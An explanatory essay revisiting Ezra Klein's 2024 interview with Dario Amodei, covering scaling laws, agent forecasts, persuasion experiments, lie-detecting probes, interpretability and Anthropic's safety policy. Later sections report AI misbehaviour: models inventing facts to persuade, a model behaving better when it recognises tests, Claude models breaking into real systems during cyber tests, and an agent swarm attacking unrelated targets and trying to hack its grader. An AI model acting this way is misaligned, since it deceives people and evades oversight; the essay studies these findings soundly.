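# "What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?" Ezra Klein's April 2024 interview with Anthropic's chief executive

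## The interview and its claim that AI improves exponentially

Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for an episode of the newspaper's podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* released on 12 April 2024. Amodei had worked for five years at OpenAI, where he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. A month before the interview, Anthropic released Claude 3, which many people considered the strongest AI model available at the time.

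Klein opened The New York Times' *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* by asking whether Amodei is right and what would follow if he is. Amodei believed that AI systems improve along an exponential curve, that the steep part of the curve was just beginning, and that systems familiar from science fiction would arrive in two to five years. The conversation also covers AI models that act on a user's behalf, drug discovery, and the power of models to persuade and mislead. Later topics include Anthropic's safety policy, the race between companies and between countries, the power of private firms, chips and energy, copyright, and what parents should teach their children.

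### Scaling laws

Amodei's belief rests on scaling laws, measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and compute grow. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, roughly the number of chips times the hours they run. Klein said the relationship between these inputs and the power of the system is exponential, and he compared it with the spread of Covid. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand after 30 days, a million after 60 and a billion after 90. He was right to warn that the scaling laws are really observations drawn from a few years of data, but his comparison with Covid gets the mathematics wrong.

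Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect at OpenAI, with Amodei as a co-author. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Their yardstick was the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token: the lower the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. Where only compute was scarce, they found

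L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the researchers split text into tokens. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

These are diminishing returns, and progress stays steady over time only if somebody keeps multiplying the inputs. If companies use ten times more compute each year, the loss falls by 11% a year and halves in about six years. Compute grows exponentially in this example, and so does its cost, which Amodei expected to rise from about $100 million per model in 2024 to $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. An epidemic, by contrast, grows without anyone paying for the next doubling, because each case produces further cases.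 The New York Times went further than Klein in its description of the episode, writing that capabilities rose slowly and then "shot up like a hockey stick". The curve of loss against compute, plotted on ordinary axes, has the opposite shape, with the largest gains at the start.

It is also impossible to tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. Amodei told Klein that GPT-1, from 2018, used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2024. With the 2020 exponent, that increase in compute lowers the loss by about 44%. No one could tell from that figure that GPT-1 produced short stretches of plausible text while Claude 3 could write working programs. Amodei's forecast depends mostly on the step from loss to ability, which is an inference from experience with earlier models. He acknowledged that his only evidence was that the predictions appeared to have been correct for the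 last few years, and said he expected by induction that they would continue to be.

Later research still supports the power law, within limits. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws for standard language models over the range of compute it tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one range to another. Kaplan and colleagues had also expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero.

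### Smooth progress and sudden reactions

Amodei said that the technology improves smoothly and can be "eerily preternaturally predictable", but that the public's response to it comes in jumps. Forecasting those jumps, he said, is a bit like guessing which musician will reach the top of the charts. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, several companies trained better models through 2021 and 2022, yet the public paid surprisingly little attention. Amodei began to wonder whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about its practical value. When ChatGPT appeared, the excitement he had expected over three years came all at once.

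The same picture explains why he disliked the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do whatever a human can do, but better. Ten years earlier, when most researchers built specialised programs such as cat detectors, he had used the term often and imagined AGI as a definite point the field would reach. By 2024 he compared it to driving to Chicago. Once you are in the city, you stop talking about Chicago and ask which street you want. He argued that models were already general. They were better than people at some things, worse at others and unable to do many more. In his view, no single point on the curve mattered technically, but some would matter to society, such as when models surpass the median drug discovery scientist.

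This description is reasonable, but a claim about a curve is hard to refute if it names no milestones. Forecasters who want a date therefore still define thresholds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They think AI will likely reach it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Amodei did give dates for a few things, including his company's own danger levels. His most detailed forecast was about agents.

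### Agents and compounding errors

An agent is an AI model that carries out a chain of actions, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. Klein's first example was Devin, a coding agent that had been announced but not yet released. Its makers said it could do the linked tasks of a junior software engineer. For his second example, Klein asked whether an AI could plan a fifth birthday party in Brooklyn for his son, who loves dragons, by proposing options and then ordering the cake, reserving the room and sending the invitations.

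Amodei thought that little stood in the way of AI agents. He recalled that as early as 2022, a model with no internet connection would respond to a request for a dinner reservation with the restaurant's correct website, and lacked only the means to act. He thought developers would need somewhat larger models, more work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and better safety and control, since an agent with a user's private information and permission to contact anyone could do real damage.

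His argument for larger models was about arithmetic. The jobs that Klein described can easily run to 20 or 30 steps, and unless each step succeeds with something like 99.9% accuracy, an error somewhere along the way becomes likely. If a chain has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole succeeds with probability p^n:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
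|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

With each tenfold cut in the error rate, a model can manage a chain of steps about ten times longer. The table also suggests another cause of sudden public reactions, besides fashion and a convenient chat window. Accuracy per step can rise gradually while the finished job goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right.

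The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair them. But a coding agent can repair errors by running a test, finding the fault and fixing it, so the table is too pessimistic about code. The assumption of equal and independent risks is also wrong. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success were a coin toss on every task, six successes in a row would happen once in 64. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the model cannot do, however many times it tries.

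Amodei expected a new generation of models every four to eight months and guessed that agents would need one to four more generations to work really well. From this he estimated 3 to 24 months, although multiplying his figures gives 4 to 32. He also said that models would start to take actions in the world within 3 to 18 months, with increasing ability.

That forecast came true in the first half of Amodei's window. In October 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic released a public test version of "computer use", which lets Claude move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic warned that the feature was still error-prone. Cognition opened Devin to paying customers in December 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025.

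Whether agents worked well by April 2026, the end of the longer period, depends on the work. The best model of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a forecaster who had expected slower progress. Office work has gone less well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In the interview, Klein and Amodei had correctly expected coding to come first. Klein said that code gives rapid feedback because it has to compile and people can check it for bugs, whereas planning a good birthday party depends on knowledge about children, places and prices that he could hardly write down. Amodei agreed that coding agents would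 advance substantially faster, and thought the distinction was a good guide to what would come in one to two years and what would take three to four.

### One scale that doubles and one that adds points

A test of the curve itself needs a measure of ability over time. The best known is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, take as their starting point, the curve is

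log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length in human time, a the ability of the particular model and b a constant common to all models. The chance is one half where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes by this method. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Some of those abilities are still improving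 exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's tasks changed between early 2025 and late 2026, so the exact ratio between readings from those dates deserves little trust. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable even on that collection, and the November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less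 than 10% in every variation. At least one forecast based on the trend proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from the start of 2026 that extrapolated the trend, added a margin, and put the horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure the forecaster soon judged too low.

Progress does not look explosive on a second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A new model gains a few points on the last one rather than doubling its score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

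Yet the two measures can describe the same progress. Both come from the same family of statistical models. Epoch reports something like the ability a, while METR reports 2^(a/b), where b is a constant. If a rises by the same amount every year, Epoch's index rises linearly and METR's time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so whether AI "improves exponentially" depends on the measure.

Lewis (2026) generalizes this objection in *General capability*. He argues that calling growth exponential requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter", and that AI capability has no such scale. A higher score is fair evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as the time they take humans rises from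 2 to 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They do not dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially.

Lewis's point seems right about capability in general. Hours of human labour at least mean something outside the test, and people who employ programmers care about them. But the unit helps only if the tasks resemble real work, and METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people used for comparison are more like new hires than people who know the project. Measured horizons could therefore double on schedule and still be much longer than those users get. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published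 about AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

There is also evidence that progress on the index has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is correct, Klein's comparison with Covid fits better now than it did in 2024, because AI is now helping to speed up its own development. It is unclear how widely this holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and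 mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can use those checks to train models.

### Drug trials and training data

Klein doubted that faster technology would bring faster results in medicine. He said drug discovery is slow largely because compounds must be tested in mice, then monkeys, then people, and he could not see how AI would supply more human subjects. Amodei replied tentatively that AI might help recruit patients, simulate parts of a trial, or analyze the whole process and find new solutions. He added that he was no expert and might be talking nonsense. The pharmaceutical firms Anthropic worked with mostly wanted help with ordinary knowledge work.

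So far the evidence favours Klein. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in June 2025 published the results of a Phase 2a trial, a small early test in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. AI helped to find the compound, but doctors still have to test it in larger and longer trials before regulators approve it. Amodei's hope that biology would move three or ten times as fast may yet come true for the laboratory stages. His idea of 100 systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, also concerns those stages.

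Amodei has fared much better on another objection, which many people held in 2024, that a model only reshuffles its training data and so can never be better than that data. He replied that the base model of Claude 3 Opus added 20-digit numbers with something like 99.9% accuracy, although the internet is full of wrong sums. It is simpler for a model to learn the method of addition than to learn to be right only 90% of the time. Memorization cannot explain the result, since there are about 10^40 pairs of such numbers. The example shows that a model can extract a rule from noisy data and apply it to new cases. But people have long known how to add and have explained it in many texts, so the example is little evidence that models can reach "Einstein level physics", the case that Amodei himself had raised.

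Stronger evidence has since come from mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic check scores each version, and the models build on the best ones. One problem it worked on was finding how many equal spheres can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. No one had found such an arrangement before, so the models could not have copied it from their training data.

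Models got there somewhat differently from Amodei's example. Claude 3's base model learned addition by predicting text. The recent gains in mathematics and coding owe much to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can verify, a technique he mentioned only in connection with agents. Where a computer can't check the answers, models have had more trouble going beyond what people already do. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

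## Persuasion, deception and whether a model knows what is true

A computer can't check whether an argument is persuasive the way it can check a sum, because an argument is persuasive only if it changes a person's mind. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt et al., 2024) used human readers in its main experiment. When models judged the arguments, their scores agreed poorly with people's reactions. Klein had read a draft of the paper, which Anthropic published three days before the episode came out.

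The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people hold fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side, 56 in all. People and several versions of Claude then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive human writer earned a bonus. The researchers prompted the models in four ways, asking for a compelling case, an expert's rhetoric, logical reasoning, or an argument that could include invented facts and sources. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. 3,832 people took part.

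Human arguments persuaded readers most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Among both small and large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The prompt that allowed models to make things up worked best overall. Amodei recalled that with this prompt, Opus was slightly more persuasive than the human writers.

As a control, people read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely moved. That rules out careless clicking, but readers may still have changed their answers out of politeness, which is easier to do on space policy than on the freezing point of water. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged this risk and several others. Most readers' opinions moved by one point or not at all, the writers were not experts in persuasion, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted or affected what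 people did.

Klein objected that the test used one-shot persuasion, a single message with no reply. A campaign cannot afford to have a person talk at length with every voter, but an AI could do it cheaply, he said, using each voter's search history and playing whatever character worked. Amodei agreed completely, and said that persuasion would probably count among the dangers at a later level of Anthropic's safety policy. Researchers have since tested conversation, personal data and cost separately.

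### Conversation, personal data and cost

Klein was right that conversation makes a model more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more, a gain of 52%. For GPT-4o the gain was 41%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

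Personal data mattered much less. The same researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained some versions on nine further details such as age and party. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than one point.

An earlier experiment had seemed to contradict this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent, including age, education and politics, the odds of the opponent ending in closer agreement with it were 81% higher than in debates between two people. They also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate in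 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% loss to a 128% gain. That range includes a small benefit, so the two experiments no longer conflict. However, neither gave a model anything as revealing as a search history, so the strongest version of Klein's claim remains untested.

The early evidence on cost was less dramatic than Klein's picture. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because a campaign must first pay to get the voter to open the chat, whether a chatbot or a person does the talking.

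Chatbots have since become better at persuading people in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the part that included a real campaign video, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 14 points and the video's was 6, though the video figure came from an earlier experiment because the video failed to play in this one. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words to someone who was paid to read them. A video can also reach people who would never start a conversation about the minimum wage.

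### More claims, fewer of them true

The biggest gains in persuasiveness came from post-training and prompting, neither of which Klein mentioned. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised persuasiveness by up to 51% through post-training, or further training after a model has learned to predict text. In their most effective method, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the listener's opinion, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was more persuasive than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

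Size helped less, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points, a diminishing return like the one in the scaling laws. Post-training made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. That supports Amodei's point that Anthropic could ban political persuasion on its own models but could not stop everyone else.

Facts also explain how AI became more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched models against four groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

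| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by about four points. But when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead vanished. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where no one can deliver claims that quickly. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points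 to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Many of the extra claims are false. In the British experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, checkers rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

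This does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Durmus and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when allowed to invent facts, but the other prompts asked for rhetoric or logic, and permission to invent facts probably also led the models to include more factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by taking a prompt that already asked for facts and telling the model to fabricate them, which did not significantly increase persuasion. Even this test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The best explanation for both results is that people respond to the number of claims and mostly do not notice whether they are true.

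Facts do not always have an advantage, either. Chen and colleagues reused the successful prompt word for word and found no overall benefit. The prompt helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. They think the difference lies mainly in the models. Without the prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take some action, such as signing a petition, and opinions changed more in conversations where it did this more. Their experiments also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British experiments, so the result is better evidence about differences between models than about politics in general.

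Deception is easiest to measure where a question has a right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for one of two options. People working alone got 70% right, compared with 62% when a human persuader with a cash incentive argued for the wrong answer and 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude was also better than the human persuaders at steering people towards the right answer.

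### Strengthening scepticism

As a defence, Amodei proposed using AI to strengthen people's scepticism and reasoning. He compared this to the way many internet users develop "an immune system" against each new kind of scam, but admitted he had no clear idea how to do it.

Some people seem to develop resistance on their own. In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people stopped following Claude towards wrong answers. People have fewer chances to catch a persuader out on political and conspiratorial claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models with permission to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Compared with people the AI had argued out of a theory, those it had misled rated it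 as more informative and trusted AI more. Later corrections undid the damage.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a simple warning cut the change in people's opinions by about half. They told some of their 3,208 participants that developers or users can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present one side of an issue. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, came closer to Amodei's idea with software that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who had the software shifted 78% less towards that aim.

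These effects are large, but the experiments tested people's resistance more than their judgment. Someone who discounts everything a chatbot says will resist manipulation but will also learn nothing from an honest chatbot. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test whether warnings weaken beneficial persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers evidence of such benefits. In that study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy with chatbots that had no instruction to persuade. Their opinions tended to move as opinions had in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material and debates it. The polls also narrowed the spread of opinion, but the chatbots did not. Warnings have another limit, which is that they work only if someone shows them, and a hostile campaign running its own chatbot has no reason to.

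Costello and colleagues propose a different remedy in their paper's title, constraining the model to the truth. This is possible only if there is a way to detect when the model departs from the truth.

### Lying and bullshit

Klein doubted that a model could tell what is true. He cited *On Bullshit* by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter chooses words for their effect and does not care whether they are true, so some of them will be true by luck. Amodei remembered Frankfurt's conclusion that this indifference is more dangerous than lying. Klein considered AI the perfect bullshitter because it was indifferent to whether its sentences were true.

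Klein's examples are weaker than his idea. He had asked an early GPT model for a college application essay about a childhood car accident he had made up, and the model added an injury, martial arts training and volunteer work with other survivors. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions might have written much the same essay. His other example was a companion chatbot that said it loved hiking in Joshua Tree, but its makers had designed it to play a character.

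The persuasion experiments fit Frankfurt's description better. Models trained or told to change minds made more claims and were less accurate, though they had not been told to lie. Their false claims were about as persuasive as their true ones.

Amodei first conceded to Klein that AI removes a cue people rely on. In ordinary online writing, he said, bad grammar and muddled thought tend to go with falsehood, whereas a model told to deceive remains just as articulate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later found that people have few other cues. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

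His second reply was more hopeful. A model's answers may not reveal whether it is lying, he said in the interview, but signals inside it sometimes do. The usual way to look for such a signal is a probe. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations x while the model reads statements that they know to be true or false, and then fit weights w and a constant b so that

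p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that goes with truth.

Amodei argued that a model has to predict both true and false text, and that this is simpler if it keeps them apart. He added that true statements support one another, while lies do not fit with them. The argument is plausible but incomplete. Conspiracy theories and novels can be internally consistent too, and a model has to predict what a particular writer would say, whether or not it is true. The signal Amodei takes for truth might therefore track what most people believe, or what sounds like an encyclopedia.

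Early probes had this problem. Azaria and Mitchell reported in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that their probes were right 71% to 83% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that such probes could fail when "not" was added to the statements. Later results are better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and tested it on cases such as a model hiding insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered it too unreliable to be a robust defence.

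### From toy models to Claude

Probes are one part of interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Klein was unimpressed by the field's recent breakthroughs, which he said gave only the vaguest idea of what was happening inside toy models. He suggested that researchers might one day understand a mind as complex as an inchworm's while companies were building a superintelligence. Amodei answered that researchers were making substantial progress on models about six months old, but he shared the worry that AI was advancing faster than interpretability.

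Klein's description was fair in April 2024 but out of date by the end of May. Until then, Anthropic's best-known result was on a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released less than three months earlier. They trained a second network to break the activations in the middle of the model into as many as 34 million "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one idea. Some corresponded to places such as the Golden Gate Bridge, others to deception or flattery. Turning a feature up changed what Claude wrote, which is evidence that the features help produce its answers.

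*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) then traced how features act on one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of its findings bears on Klein's dispute with Amodei. By default, a group of features leads the model to say that it cannot answer. When a question concerns something familiar, other features switch that group off. Some invented answers arise when a person's name is familiar enough to switch the group off, but the model knows little else about them. So the model does have an internal signal for whether it knows something, as Amodei hoped, but the signal can be wrong.

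The same research complicates his story about addition. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the total along one path, works out the last digit along another and combines the results. Asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer is right but the explanation is wrong, so asking a model how it reasons can't replace examining its internal computation.

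By late 2025, interpretability had become part of Anthropic's safety testing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that the model recognized some test scenarios as artificial. When they suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour in a test may depend partly on recognizing that it is being tested, and researchers could not have established this from its answers alone.

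Most of what happens inside these models remains unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. An agent that works for a day produces far more text. Amodei told Klein that a pause in development would have to provide time to understand what happens inside models. In his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

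## AI Safety Levels and the dilemma of a safety company in a race

Anthropic had a written policy for deciding when to pause, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first issued in September 2023. Amodei called it a "plan" in the interview. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when containing different viruses, and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

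### What the levels meant

Amodei placed the models of April 2024 at ASL-2. ASL-3 concerned the misuse of biology and cyber technology. In biology, a model would reach it if national security experts judged that it substantially increased the risk of bioweapons compared with a Google search. Anthropic had not settled on a number, but Amodei suggested that AI might account for 20% of the total risk of a biological attack, or that it might raise the risk by 20%. These thresholds differ slightly, because an AI that accounts for 20% of the total risk has raised the risk from other sources by 25%. A bigger problem is that biological attacks are too rare for anyone to know the baseline risk. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with particular tasks, but they have to guess how much that help adds to the chance of an attack.

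A model would reach ASL-4 if it greatly strengthened the offensive power of a state such as North Korea, China or Russia, or if it came close to being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Amodei thought this level was perhaps one step short of models that raise "truly existential questions". He admitted that Anthropic had not fully specified the level.

The written policy of the time was stricter about autonomy than Amodei's summary. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model's early ability to replicate autonomously was originally enough to trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision redefined ASL to mean a set of safeguards rather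 than the models that need them. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

### The forecasts and the break-ins

When Klein asked how far away the higher levels were, Amodei said ASL-3 could easily come in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, within the period he gave, but did so as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that its new model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this.

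Amodei expected ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028. That forecast can't be checked as stated, because Anthropic never finished defining the level. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic uses ASLs only to describe safeguards on existing models. For future models, it prefers to specify what a developer must argue about the risks, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

The abilities Amodei described are easier to check. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued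 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The destructive cyber ability that Amodei assigned to ASL-3 has therefore appeared.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the autonomy he assigned to ASL-4, because breaking into a system during an assigned task is much easier than surviving afterwards without help. A more alarming case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable models could take over the entire internet, though nobody was hurt in the actual incident. On the military side, the nearest thing to ASL-4 may be the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that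 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about cyberattacks, which is odd given these events. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. For example, if chips and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubled progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective, because two years of gains would happen in one.

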